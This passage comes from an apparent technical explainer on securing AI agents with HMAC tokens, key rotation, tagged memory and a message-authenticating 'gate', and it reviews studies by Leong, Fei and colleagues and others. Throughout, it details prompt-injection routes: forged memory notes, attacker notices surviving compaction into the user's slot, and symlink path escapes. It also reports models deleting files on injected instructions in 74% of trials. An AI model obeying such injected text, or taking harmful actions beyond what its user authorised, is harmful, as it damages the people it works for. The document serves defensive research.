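| 3 ms | | Marks it as used |
| 4 ms | Pays $900 | Pays $900 |

Both requests pass because the second lookup happens before the first mark. The check and the mark have to be one atomic operation, meaning that no other request can act between them. A database can provide this if each identifier may appear only once in a table. The verifier doesn't look anything up beforehand. It tries to insert the identifier, and the database accepts only one of the two insertions:

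```
if insert_if_absent(used_tokens, record.id):
    run(record.tool, record.args)
else:
    refuse
```

The function mark_as_used in the firm's earlier pseudocode has to work in this way.

The verifier should mark the token as used before it makes the payment. If it crashes between the two steps, the token no longer works but the supplier hasn't been paid, so the bookkeeper can check the account and approve the payment again. If the verifier paid first and crashed before marking the token, the agent could use the token to pay a second time.

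Marking a token as used can also cancel it. If the bookkeeper clicks "Approve" by mistake, the approval page can try to insert the token's identifier before the verifier does. If the insert succeeds, the verifier will reject the token. If it fails, the verifier has already accepted the token and she needs to contact the bank.

Leong's paper offers little evidence about simultaneous requests. It mentions component tests of concurrent replay without giving their results, and elsewhere lists concurrent requests with shared state as untested. The 452 reuses were sequential, so a verifier with the fault in the table could have passed that test.

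### Deriving keys from a master key

The firm currently uses one signing key for everything, so a leak would let an attacker forge payments as well as deletions. It can compute a separate key for each purpose from one master key, so that it doesn't have to store and replace a random key for each.

Krawczyk and Eronen (2010), in *HMAC-based Extract-and-Expand Key Derivation Function (HKDF)*, the specification known as RFC 5869, describe a method with two steps. The first turns the master secret into a key of fixed length:

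PRK = HMAC(salt, master secret)

The salt is an optional random value that doesn't need to be secret. This step is for secrets whose randomness is unevenly spread. If the master secret is already a random key, the firm can skip the step and use the master key as PRK. The second step computes output blocks of 32 bytes each if the hash function is SHA-256:

*T*₁ = HMAC(PRK, info ‖ 0x01)

*T*₂ = HMAC(PRK, *T*₁ ‖ info ‖ 0x02)

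and so on, until there are enough bytes. For one 32-byte signing key, *T*₁ is enough.

The "info" value is a label that ties the key to its purpose, such as "deletion approvals, 2 November 2026". A different label gives a key that looks unrelated. Someone who steals the deletion key for 2 November can't feasibly work out the master key, the payment key or the deletion key for 3 November. But Krawczyk and Eronen warn that HKDF doesn't add randomness, so a master key based on a weak password is still easy to guess.

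The firm can now keep the master key in a key service and give the verifier only the keys for the current day. The verifier should delete the old keys a few minutes after midnight, once the last tokens from the previous day have expired. The expiry field doesn't make an old key harmless, because an attacker who has the key can forge a record with any expiry time.

AWS uses derived keys in Signature Version 4, its method for authenticating requests. Each customer has a secret access key. To sign a request, the customer's program computes a chain of four keys, which AWS defines as follows:

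date key = HMAC("AWS4" ‖ secret access key, date)

region key = HMAC(date key, region)

service key = HMAC(region key, service)

signing key = HMAC(service key, "aws4_request")

A region is a geographical group of data centres. As in a macaroon, each result becomes the key for the next step.

The program then uses the signing key to compute a tag over the request's time, its scope and a hash of its contents. It sends the tag with the scope in readable form, for example "20261102/us-east-1/s3/aws4_request", and an identifier for the secret access key. AWS can use these to find the secret and repeat the calculation.

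How much damage a leak can cause depends on which key leaks. In every case, the customer's permissions still apply.

| Leaked key | Requests that an attacker can sign |
|---|---|
| Signing key | Requests to one service in one region, dated that day |
| Date key | Requests to any service in any region, dated that day |
| Secret access key | Any request, until the customer revokes the key |

These limits depend on the receiver checking them. AWS rejects a request if the region or service in its scope doesn't match the request itself.

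A daily key can also remain useful for more than a day. Programs can use it to create links that give temporary access to files in S3, Amazon's storage service. AWS lets these links last up to seven days because the signing key stays valid that long. An attacker who steals Monday's S3 signing key on Wednesday could probably create a link dated Monday and use it until the following Monday.

### Replacing the signing key

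Anyone who obtains the master key can derive every later daily key, so the firm must be able to replace the master key without stopping payments. Replacing a signing key that the firm uses directly follows the same procedure, so the example below leaves out derivation.

Each token needs a key identifier, such as "k1", so the verifier can select the right key. The verifier has to read this field before it can check the tag, so it must treat the identifier as untrusted. It should look for the identifier only in its own short list and reject any token whose identifier isn't there. If an attacker changes "k1" to "k2", the tag won't match under the other key.

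With tokens that last five minutes, a planned rotation could go like this:

| Time | Step | Keys the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The firm creates k2 and gives it to the verifier and the issuer, which continues to use k1 | k1 and k2 |
| 12:05 | A test token made with k2 passes the verifier's checks | k1 and k2 |
| 12:10 | The issuer starts using k2 for all new tokens | k1 and k2 |
| 12:15 | The last tokens made with k1 expire | k1 and k2 |
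| 12:20 | The firm removes k1 from the verifier and destroys it | k2 |

The verifier must have the new key before the issuer starts using it, or every new payment will fail until the verifier receives the key. The overlap after 12:10 is for tokens that the bookkeeper approved just before the change. It needs to last only for a token's maximum lifetime, plus a margin for clock differences. The extra minutes in this schedule allow for small delays.

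During the overlap, a thief who has k1 can still forge tokens. The verifier can't prevent this by accepting k1 only for tokens dated before 12:10, because the thief can write an earlier time into the record. A planned rotation can have an overlap, but after a suspected leak the firm should remove k1 from every verifier immediately, even if the issuer has no new key yet. All unused approvals made with k1 then stop working, but the bookkeeper has only a few to repeat because no genuine token lasts longer than five minutes.

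AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* recommends that companies running agents be able to cut off a compromised agent identity within minutes. The same target is reasonable for HMAC keys, although the guide deals with certificates and access tokens. The guide also recommends automatic rotation and warns that shared, static keys are hard to replace. A firm that has never practised replacing a key may find during an emergency that an old copy of the verifier still accepts k1.

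The firm has to find out how the old key, k1, leaked before it puts the new key, k2, into use. If the attacker can still read the issuer's memory, k2 will leak as well. The firm also has to review the payments that the verifier accepted with k1, since a valid tag no longer distinguishes the bookkeeper's approvals from the attacker's.

Rotating keys on a regular schedule mainly helps with leaks that nobody notices. If a thief copies the key at a random moment, replacing it every 90 days leaves an average of 45 days to forge tokens. Replacing it daily cuts the average to 12 hours, which is still long enough to empty an account. Keeping the key out of reach helps more than rotating it more often.

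Leong's prototype doesn't implement rotation or revocation. Its keys exist only while the program runs, and the paper lists key rotation and durable counters among the features a production system would need. The results therefore don't show whether a verifier can change keys without rejecting genuine tokens or continuing to accept old ones.

Rotation shortens the time in which an attacker can use a stolen token or key, but an attacker who can steer an agent into obtaining fresh tokens doesn't need to steal either. If the firm's policy engine issues a token for every payment below $1,000, an injected request for $900 will get a token that is unused, unexpired and made with the newest key.

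## Authenticating user messages and stored memory

A flat limit of $1,000 stays the same whatever the bookkeeper asks for. The policy engine could instead derive its rules from her request. If she asks only for a comparison of September's invoices, the engine lets the agent read that folder but blocks a $900 payment, whatever an email says. Progent, a research system, works this way. It gives the user's request and the list of tools to a language model, which writes a policy, and ordinary code checks every tool call against that policy. Fei and colleagues call such a program a request-derived authoriser.

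The issuer is then only as reliable as the text it treats as her request. The agent's records also contain emails, tool results and old notes. If the issuer mistakes an attacker's sentence for hers, it will permit the attacker's payment and issue a token with a valid tag. The verifier can't detect the mistake, because every field in the token matches the call.

When a message arrives from the user's browser, the harness can identify its source. Software easily loses this information when it saves the text and reads it back later, as it does with an agent's memory and the summaries that replace long conversations.

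### Tags on memory records

Suppose the agent's long-term memory contains a note with the stationery supplier's account number. An attacker who can write to the memory file could add a note that the bookkeeper has approved deleting all old invoices. When the model read both notes, nothing would mark the second as a forgery.

Leong checks the notes before the model sees them. The program that saves a legitimate note also computes an HMAC tag over it. When the agent searches its memory, a program outside the model recomputes the tag of each retrieved note and drops any note whose tag is missing or wrong. The forged approval never enters the context window, so its wording can't influence the model. In Leong's sandbox, this check rejected every forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record.

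The sandbox's five-minute limit is too short for notes that should last for months, so a real memory needs another way to recognise outdated ones. If the supplier changes banks, the note with the old account still has a valid tag. To catch this, each note could include a version number, with the latest number stored where the agent can't change it.

Deletion is harder to notice. If an attacker removes the note "Call the supplier before paying a new account", the remaining notes still pass verification. Leong acknowledges that tags on single records can't reveal the deletion. The firm would need another tag over the complete list of notes.

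A more basic problem is that the agent writes most of its own notes. If a steered agent writes "The bookkeeper wants all refunds sent to this account", the memory program will tag that note too. Fei and colleagues cite a proof by Yedidel Louck that no defence can reliably undo this by examining a note's content or derivation history, so the program has to record the origin when it saves the text. The tag should therefore cover an origin field, and the policy engine should take permissions only from notes that came directly from the bookkeeper.

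Tags on memory also don't protect against false text from other sources. An attacker can put the same false approval in a tool's output, which reaches the model without passing through memory. Leong concludes that the check has to cover every channel that brings in outside text.

Leong also simulated such a filter on 37 models, without using tags, by replacing unverified text with a short notice. When the attack was in a memory record or a tool result, none of 10,245 responses called the deletion tool. In another scenario, the filter removed the whole memory update and left only a request to "proceed with the scheduled maintenance". Five older OpenAI models still called the tool at least sometimes, and GPT-4.1-mini did so every time. The deletion function therefore needs its own token check even if every note in the context is genuine.

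### A summary in the user's place

A long conversation eventually outgrows the context window. The harness then performs compaction: it asks a model to summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, insert this summary as a user message. (Codex does so when it compacts on the user's machine.)

A request-derived authoriser usually looks for the request in the latest user message, a position that Fei and colleagues call the request slot. After all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, this slot contained the summary. They had set low limits to make the products compact often, so the count doesn't measure how often users run into the problem. The code of eight other harnesses also puts summaries in the request slot.

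In one example, a user asks a banking agent how much she spent in March. One of the transactions contains an instruction to pay the attacker. The agent attempts the payment, but Progent blocks it because its policy for a question about spending permits no transfers. The harness then compacts the conversation into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. When the user next sends a message, Progent uses the summary to derive a policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

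Progent's own integrations derive a policy only once per session, which would have prevented this. Fei and colleagues changed Progent to derive a new policy for each request because the fixed policy was hardly usable. The agent completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions with the fixed policy, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request. The experiments show a weakness in a combination the researchers built, although reviewers in existing products also judge actions against the user's messages.

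To test whether the summary's position was the cause, the researchers put different texts in that position and counted how many policies named the attacker's account.

| Text in the request slot | Policies naming the attacker |
|---|---|
| "Please continue from where we left off" | 0 of 30 |
| The user's earlier request, repeated | 0 of 30 |
| The summary | 16 of 30 |
| The follow-up message, with the summary supplied as a tool result instead | 0 of 28 |

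Text that was harmless as a tool result became dangerous when it appeared as a user message. Telling the summarising model to leave out account numbers didn't solve the problem, because the policy then often left the recipient unspecified, which permits a payment to anyone. With a prompt written to suppress such details, the policy still permitted the attacker's transfer in 41% of banking episodes.

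Compaction is only one way for other people's text to end up in a user message. By default, smolagents, a library for building agents, passes tool results to the model as user messages. In a banking test of smolagents with Progent added, all 16 policies named the attacker, and the agent completed the attack in 11 cases. Misattribution also happens without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report of a summary that presented the assistant's plan as the user's authorisation.

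### When the user has already named the payee

A user might expect to be safe after giving the correct account herself. The researchers tested this with a rent payment:

1. The user gives the agent her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, written by the attacker, states a different account as plain information. It contains no instruction to the agent.
3. The harness compacts the conversation.
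4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries. The researchers then had GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 derive policies from the summaries and from the user's original messages, and checked whether the policies would allow a payment to the account in the notice.

| Policy derived from | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) |
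| The user's own messages | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The summaries recorded both accounts next to each other, and nothing in the policy generator's input showed which one the user had given. When GPT-5.5 received the user's own messages as input, it authorised the payment to the right account in every session.

An agent may not make a payment just because a policy permits it, so the researchers also ran an agent under these policies. GPT-5.4-mini read the summary and paid the account in the notice in 33 of 80 episodes. When the policy came from the user's own words, the model attempted this payment 34 times, and the policy blocked every attempt.

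Obvious attacks were much less effective than plain data. When the notice contained an instruction addressed to the agent, the summaries flagged it and no policy derived from them permitted the payment. In live Claude Code sessions with Claude Opus 5.5, the summaries also flagged most injected instructions. But when the notice contained only the words "Rent account" and a number, four of five sessions produced a policy that let the agent redirect the rent. Five sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the problem isn't limited to replayed transcripts.

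### Why a better summary is not enough

Fei and colleagues proved a bound that explains this difference. It limits how much more often a system that judges text alone can accept an account from a genuine notice than from a forged one.

To prove this, let *g*(*t*) be the probability that the system permits the payment when it reads the text *t*. Then *p*_L is the average of *g* over genuine texts, and *p*_A is its average over forged ones. Since *g* lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of text. A system can reach this limit by accepting exactly those texts that are more probable under the genuine distribution than under the forged one, although this requires knowing both distributions.

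Suppose forged notices are identical to genuine ones except that one in ten forgeries contains a formatting slip that genuine notices never have. The distance is then 0.1. The best rule refuses notices with the slip and accepts all others, so it accepts every genuine notice and 90% of the forged ones. If the attacker corrects the slip, any rule will accept forged notices as often as genuine ones.

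An instruction addressed to the agent is easy to flag in a rent notice because it doesn't belong there, but a false account number can look like a normal part of the notice. A more capable summarising model may catch more slips, but it can't identify the false number if nothing in the text distinguishes it from a real one.

Before compaction, the authoriser has the harness's labels as well as the text, and these mark each message as coming from the user or from a tool. The labels are enough to protect an account that the user stated herself. They don't help if she says "Pay the account in the notice", because a genuine notice and a forged one arrive through the same tool, so the firm has to authenticate the notice itself, for example by checking the landlord's digital signature.

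### How the gate works

Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the authoriser different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the authoriser receives only the user's own messages, word for word, through a checking program called the gate. Tools the developer trusts can also contribute text, but the bookkeeper's firm could start with her messages alone.

When she sends a message, the program that receives it gives it the next number in the session, *i*, and computes a tag:

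*w*ᵢ = HMAC(*K*_turn, "turn" ‖ session ‖ *i* ‖ origin ‖ text)

At compaction, a trusted program called the packager collects all the tagged messages, checks their tags and numbers, and copies them unchanged. It then computes a second tag over the whole list:

σ = HMAC(*K*_list, "list" ‖ session ‖ *b* ‖ *m* ‖ *r*₁ ‖ … ‖ *r*ₘ)

Here *b* is the compaction's sequence number, *m* is the number of messages, and each *r* is a message together with its own tag. The two keys are independent, and length prefixes separate the fields.

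Before the authoriser derives a new policy, the gate checks both kinds of tag. It also checks that the messages are numbered from 1 to *m* without gaps, that *m* equals the number of messages the receiving program has tagged so far, and that nobody has used compaction number *b* before. If every check succeeds, the gate forwards the messages in order. If any check fails, the authoriser installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

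Suppose the bookkeeper sends three messages: the landlord's account number, "Pay this month's rent" and "Cancel that, he has waived it". The harness saves the session in a file that the agent can write to, and a prompt injection makes the agent tamper with the file.

| Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|
| The agent adds a user message naming another account | The forged message has no valid tag of its own |
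| The agent replaces the cancellation with a second copy of "Pay this month's rent", or swaps the two messages | The numbers are out of order, and the list no longer matches σ |
| The agent hides the cancellation before the packager sees it | The list has two messages, but the receiving program has counted three |
| The agent presents a complete list from an earlier compaction | The gate has already used that compaction number |
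| The agent copies messages from another session | The tags contain the other session's name |

The first three defences can't replace one another. The copied payment request has a genuine tag, so tags on single messages wouldn't reveal the copying. If the agent hides the cancellation early enough, the packager computes a genuine tag over the shortened list, and messages 1 and 2 are still in order. Only the separate count reveals that message 3 is missing.

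Under the gate's assumptions, the policy generator receives either all of the user's messages in order or nothing. An attacker who can damage the records can therefore stop the agent from working, but can't choose what the policy permits.

Fei and colleagues also bound the chance that the policy then names the attacker's account by coincidence. A policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings. If the account number has *h* bits of randomness that the user's messages don't reveal, the chance is at most ℓ² × 2⁻ʰ. For a policy of 2,000 characters and an account number of 16 random digits, the bound is about 1 in 2.5 billion. It doesn't cover a policy that leaves the recipient unspecified.

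### What the gate assumes

The receiving program must tag only what really comes from the user. Text the user pastes counts as theirs, so in the phishing exercise where an employee pasted a colleague's prompt into Claude Code, the prompt would pass every check. The gate protects the record of what the user sent, even if they sent it by mistake.

Authentication works only if the keys stay secret and HMAC is as hard to forge as cryptographers believe. Fei and colleagues keep the keys in the harness's memory, outside any file or environment variable that the agent's tools can read. If the agent runs code on the same machine, the firm must also isolate the harness from that code.

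Stored messages must keep the same bytes. If a database converts an accented letter to a different Unicode encoding, the tag fails verification and the agent loses all its permissions until someone repairs the record.

The counters must survive a restart, and the packager must sign only one list for each compaction. If restoring a backup resets the gate's counter, an old list becomes valid again.

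### Forty attacked episodes

To test the whole system, Fei and colleagues reran 40 attacked episodes from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. The table shows how many of the 40 policies named the attacker, how many attacks the agent completed, and how many of the user's own tasks it finished.

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Policies naming the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
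|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages, without a summary | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

No attack got past the gate when the agent read a summary. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also succeeded without compaction. In a few episodes, the policy would still have permitted the attacker's payment because the user's request had not specified the recipient.

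These results are weaker evidence for the gate than they may seem. Even if the episodes were a random sample of attacks, zero successes in 40 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. Moving the summary into a tool result, without any tags, also stopped every attack, and the agent completed only one fewer task than with the gate. The rent test gives a better reason for the gate. In every session, a policy derived only from "Pay this month's rent" left the recipient unrestricted, because the account number was in an earlier message.

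The researchers then attacked the gate's records directly by altering 76 banking transcripts in eight ways, including replaying, reordering, splicing and deleting messages, for a total of 608 trials. In every trial, the gate passed on either exactly the user's messages or nothing. A version without the separate count accepted a list with a missing message in all 76 transcripts, and a version that only tagged single messages accepted every replay. Because ordinary code decides these cases, the trials are best seen as a search for programming errors.

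### When labels are enough

OpenAI has adopted a simpler remedy for Codex. A reviewing program called Guardian checks risky actions against what the user authorised, and since 15 October 2026 it has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues tested Guardian with a saved summary they had altered to include a false payment request attributed to the user. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 transfers to the attacker, and the later version approved none.

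The researchers also built their own filter that ignores any message labelled as a summary. Within a single process, the filter gave the authoriser the same text as the gate did in all 40 episodes. It failed when the records passed through a file that the agent could write, because the agent could add or copy messages with the right label.

The bookkeeper's firm may therefore not need HMAC for this purpose. If the harness keeps her messages in a database that the agent can't write to, the authoriser can read them from there, and Fei and colleagues agree that the gate then needs no tags. Tags are necessary when the messages pass through storage that the agent can write to, such as Claude Code's session files.

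Where the firm does need them, they add little overhead. Verification took between 0.25 and 0.40 milliseconds per request, and each session needs two 32-byte keys, three counters and a 32-byte tag for every user message and compaction. When nobody tampered with the records, the gate always released the complete list. But the list never gets shorter, so a bookkeeper who pastes long documents into the chat would give the policy generator more text to process at every request. Nobody has yet reported on the gate in a production harness.

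### Schemes that put tags in the prompt

The gate keeps its tags away from the model. Some other designs put tags in the prompt, where the model is supposed to use them to tell trusted from untrusted text.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) asks the model to sort its own answers. For each query, the program generates five secret tags with HMAC. Two enclose the user's instruction and the outside text. The model uses the other three to mark its reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answers to any other instructions it finds. The program then extracts the answer to the user and discards the rest.

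The tag for the user's answer changes with every query, so an attacker can't guess it. But the tag is in the model's context, so an attacker can inject an instruction to put their own answer inside it. The program checks only that the tag is present, so the defense depends on the model enclosing the right answer. A random string would work just as well as an HMAC tag, because the tag isn't computed from the answer it encloses.

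When the attacker knew the method, GPT-3.5 still resisted every attack in the tests. With the smallest version of Llama 3, 26% to 34% of attacks succeeded, depending on the task the attacker wanted done. The quality of ordinary answers also fell, with GPT-3.5's score dropping from 7.94 to 6.91 on a ten-point scale. Both models are long out of date. Wang and colleagues note that the method depends on how well a model follows instructions, and that developers have to design new prompts for each application.

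Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, divide the work between code and the model. They enclose each user message and tool result in markers that contain a short hash of the text and its origin. A program can reject text whose hash is wrong before the model reads it. They compare this scheme to signing requests with HMAC but don't specify the secret key that would stop an attacker from recomputing the hash. The hashes in their examples are eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, long.

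A correct hash doesn't make the text safe, so the prompt also instructs the model to distrust anything inside the markers. The model still makes the final judgment about an injected instruction. One example, close to the bookkeeper's case, is an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. The proposed defences include a rule that a person must confirm bank accounts, but this rule is also part of the prompt, and the model may fail to apply it. Another part of the framework can restrict the agent to reading, and code enforces that limit. Neelou and colleagues report no tests of the framework and acknowledge that models may interpret the instructions differently.

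In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), each prompt, including those the agent writes for itself during a task, carries a public-key signature, a copy of the user's original prompt and a policy. Each new prompt's policy permits only what the previous prompt, the tool and the organisation all permit, and it keeps every earlier prohibition. If the bookkeeper's first request rules out access to password files, no later prompt in the chain can restore it. A program makes the final check of the caller's signature and the combined policy before each tool call. A language model also estimates how far the task has drifted from the original request, but its score is only advisory.

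The scheme protects the saved history with a chain of hashes:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(*H*ₙ ‖ signature of the tool call ‖ result)

If someone later edits a result, the hashes after it in the chain no longer match. But if the agent fetches an email containing an injected instruction, the chain includes the email as the genuine result of a permitted call, and the hashes still match.

The agent signs its prompts with its own private key, so a steered agent's prompts have valid signatures too. The policy has to stop the harmful ones, and Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their scheme doesn't prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. They report that the scheme detected every attack in six categories with no false alarms. However, they withheld the full details of the evaluation, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform the scheme extends. For one category, in which the attacker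 rewords a request to hide its purpose, they list the advisory score as the defence, so the code they describe can't by itself account for the perfect result.

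## A sandbox experiment on HMAC checks with three models

Leong also tests tagged memory records and deletion tokens together, in a sandbox where a model makes the calls and an accepted call deletes real files. The results below come from the paper's 20 October 2026 version, which corrects or withdraws several claims in the first version, from August.

An earlier version of the test had 1,050 trials but showed little about the tokens. Each trial made one model call and deleted nothing, and every legitimate request that got through used a harmless tool, such as the one for listing files. The verifier never had to accept a token, so one that refused every token would have produced the same results.

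### How a trial worked

The new test used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trial had up to five steps:

1. The harness passes a memory record to an admission check, which verifies its tag, its age and whether it is a repeat.
2. If the record passes, the harness puts it into the model's context, labelled as a verified memory record.
3. The harness calls the model up to three times. The model may list or archive files without a token, but a privileged call, such as a deletion, requires one.
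4. The verifier looks for a token and compares the path in the model's call with the folder in the token, /workspace/temp. If it refuses, the model sees the refusal and can try again.
5. A separate program compares snapshots of the directory tree from before and after.

The runtime hides any token from the model. The snapshots would show if a file was deleted even though the verifier logged a refusal. In the 600 trials that reached a model, the log and the snapshots always agreed, and each recorded 151 deletions.

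The experiment ran each of nine scenarios 50 times per model, for 1,350 trials in all. The table splits one scenario, a malicious record with a token available, into its four kinds of target.

| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record tagged with the wrong key | 150 | All rejected |
| Record altered after tagging | 150 | All rejected |
| Genuine record, 400 seconds old | 150 | All rejected |
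| Genuine record, already used | 150 | All rejected |
| Plain text without a tag | 150 | All rejected |
| Malicious record with a valid tag, no token | 150 | 123 privileged attempts, none executed |
| The same with a token, target outside the folder | 36 | 31 privileged attempts, none executed |
| The same with a token, path leaves the folder through ".." | 36 | 21 attempts, none executed |
| The same with a token, path leaves the folder through a symbolic link | 36 | 34 attempts, none executed |
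| The same with a token, target inside the folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
| Deletion approved by the owner, with a token | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Request to list or archive files | 150 | At least one tool call in 146 trials |

The first five rows are the 750 forged, altered, replayed or untagged records. The admission check rejected each one for the expected reason, before any model call. Ordinary code rejects a wrong tag every time, so 750 rejections are hardly better evidence than a handful. They show that the program applies its checks correctly to these records, but not how it would fare against someone who studies it and adapts, and Leong doesn't claim that they do.

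The trials with a model also tested the verifier on paths the models wrote themselves. Of the 31 attempts on targets outside the folder, three named no path. Adding the other 28 to the 21 and 34 in the next two rows gives 83 attempts to delete something outside the token's scope, and the verifier refused them all. If the attempts were independent, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.5%. But they all came from sixteen malicious texts and three models, so a different text might still expose a gap.

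### The symbolic link

Those 34 attempts are the most useful part of the test for anyone writing a verifier. The sandbox had a symbolic link in /workspace/temp that pointed to the project folder, which was elsewhere.

Leong ran two path checks on every attempt, but only the second determined whether the attempt was allowed. The first, taken from the earlier version of the test, used only the text of the path. It resolved any ".." and compared the beginning of the path with the permitted folder. It caught all 21 attempts that used "..", but would have allowed all 34 that used the link. The second check used the file system to find where the path actually led, and refused all 34.

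The text-only check would have allowed the deletion of files outside the scope in 28 of the 36 trials. This number comes from replaying the models' recorded calls, so it doesn't account for what the models might have done after a successful deletion. The fault doesn't depend on the models. In a test of nine fixed paths, the text-only check was wrong about the two that went through a link, and the second check was right about all nine.

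The bookkeeper's file server would have this problem if somebody put a shortcut to the ledgers in the invoice folder. *L3M* (2026) describes a runtime for agents that write their own tools. This runtime is stricter and does not follow symbolic links at all. That is simpler to get right, but it also blocks links that people use for good reasons.

The sandbox contained only one link. It had no chains of links, hard links (second names for the same file) or mounted drives, and its delete function removed only files, not folders. A verifier that passes this test could still fail in any of these untested cases.

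### Valid tag, valid token, unwanted deletion

In 42 trials, the malicious record had a valid tag and contained a request to delete files inside the folder that the token covered. This could happen if a memory program tagged everything it stored, including an attacker's text. The models deleted files in 31 of these trials (74%).

Every check worked as designed, since the tag was genuine, the token was unexpired and the path was in scope. Maloyan concedes that AttestMCP's tags and permission table have the same limit.

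When the owner had approved a deletion, the models carried it out in 120 of 150 trials (80%). The system performed unwanted deletions almost as often, and with so few trials the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant. The verifier had no information that could distinguish unwanted deletions from approved ones.

The 74% is specific to this experiment and is not a general rate for prompt injection. The harness had told the models that the record was verified, which gave them a reason to obey it. The token also covered a whole folder and was available before the model read anything. A token for one exact file, like the ones the bookkeeper approves, would have limited the attacker to deleting that file. Firms that need broader tokens have to limit the harm in other ways.

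Newer models might also follow such records less often, and all three models in the sandbox have successors. In a separate test by Leong, which used prepared conversations and no filter, the Gemini 2.5 models carried out 80 to 100% of the attacks, while Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash carried out at most 2.5%.

### How the output limit changed both figures

Claude Sonnet 5 at first looked less useful and safer than the other two models, completing only 25 of 50 approved deletions and 3 of 14 malicious ones. Much of the difference came from the harness, which cut off each answer after 500 tokens (word fragments, not verification tokens), sometimes before Claude had made its call.

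Leong repeated the trials with the old limit and with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| | Original run, 500 tokens | Repeat, 500 tokens | Repeat, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved deletions: GPT-5.1 | 48 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Approved deletions: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Approved deletions: Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| **Approved deletions: all three** | **120 of 150** | **121 of 150** | **144 of 150** |
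| Malicious deletions: GPT-5.1 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Malicious deletions: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Malicious deletions: Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| **Malicious deletions: all three** | **31 of 42** | **32 of 42** | **36 of 42** |

The new limit had a clear effect on approved deletions. Under the old limit, 33 of Claude's 50 trials contained an answer that was too long, and under the new limit none did. The effect on malicious deletions is less certain because each figure for Claude rests on 14 trials, so a difference of this size could be chance. Claude still refused or ignored 6 of the 14 malicious records under the new limit, so the old limit doesn't explain all of its caution.

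Even 144 of 150 overstates how useful the agent was, because a trial counted as a success once the model had deleted one permitted file. Leong found that Gemini removed everything the owner had asked it to in 40 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 21 and Claude in 17. Claude finished every request that named a specific cache and none that covered a whole directory. So the bookkeeper would have to check whether any of her 200 duplicates were left.

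### What the verifier did not cover

The verifier protected only the tools on its list. In three calls, Gemini tried to use a code-execution tool that wasn't on the list. The sandbox only returned a dummy result, but a real code-execution tool could have deleted files without a token. The function for listing files also accepted any path, so a model could list files outside the permitted folder, though it couldn't delete them.

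The experiment shows that the harness keeps rejected memory records out of the model's context, but not that the model reads only authenticated bytes. After checking a record, the harness built the context from the text it had originally received instead of the stored copy that had passed the check. The two were identical here, but they might differ in a larger program, and the test wouldn't reveal it.

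### The 473 red-team cases

Leong also assembled 473 attack cases, many of them written by GPT-5.1, and reports one successful bypass, the record with a future date. The search was less thorough than the number of cases implies, because 440 of them never reached the verifier.

In those 440, eight models read validly tagged malicious records, and some tried to make a privileged call. No token existed in any of these cases, so the verifier would have had to refuse whatever the models did, and the results list them as "not bypassed" without running the check. Only 33 cases tested the code:

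| Type | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that try to leave the permitted folder | 12 | 0 |
| Misspelled or disguised tool names | 11 | 0 |
| Different encodings of the same record | 5 | 0 |
| Replay and timing | 5 | 1 |

At least two of the 33 were genuine records that the program should accept, which leaves about 30 bypass attempts. One success in about 30 is much more worrying than one in 473, and it suggests that more cases of this kind would be worth writing.

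For the path cases, the original script decided whether an attack had succeeded by repeating the verifier's calculation, so it could not have found a mistake in that calculation. The corrected script treats all 12 paths as out of scope regardless of what the verifier computes, and the verifier still rejects them. GPT-5.1 wrote its attacks in a single pass without seeing any results, so the battery does not test an attacker who learns from each refusal.

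### What the October version withdrew

The first version incorrectly stated that Leong had notified the affected companies and released the code and data. The October version withdraws both statements and comes with no code or data.

It also withdraws the claim that GPT-4.1-mini recognised a forged instruction in 98.7% of trials and obeyed it in 99.3%. A program had counted a response as recognition if it contained strings such as "fabricat", but most of these responses denied any problem, with phrases like "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim". Leong repeated the trials and had two other models judge the full responses. In none of the 150 trials did both judges find that the model had recognised the forgery. It had treated the instruction as plausible and carried it out.

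Another correction concerns how often 29 models obeyed forged instructions to delete files. The first version gave an average of 1.21%. The same 14,294 trials give very different rates depending on which calls count:

| Calls that count as a harmful deletion | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Those that name the protected folder | 1.21% |
| Those that name it or a folder containing it | 12.9% |
| All delete calls | 20.2% |

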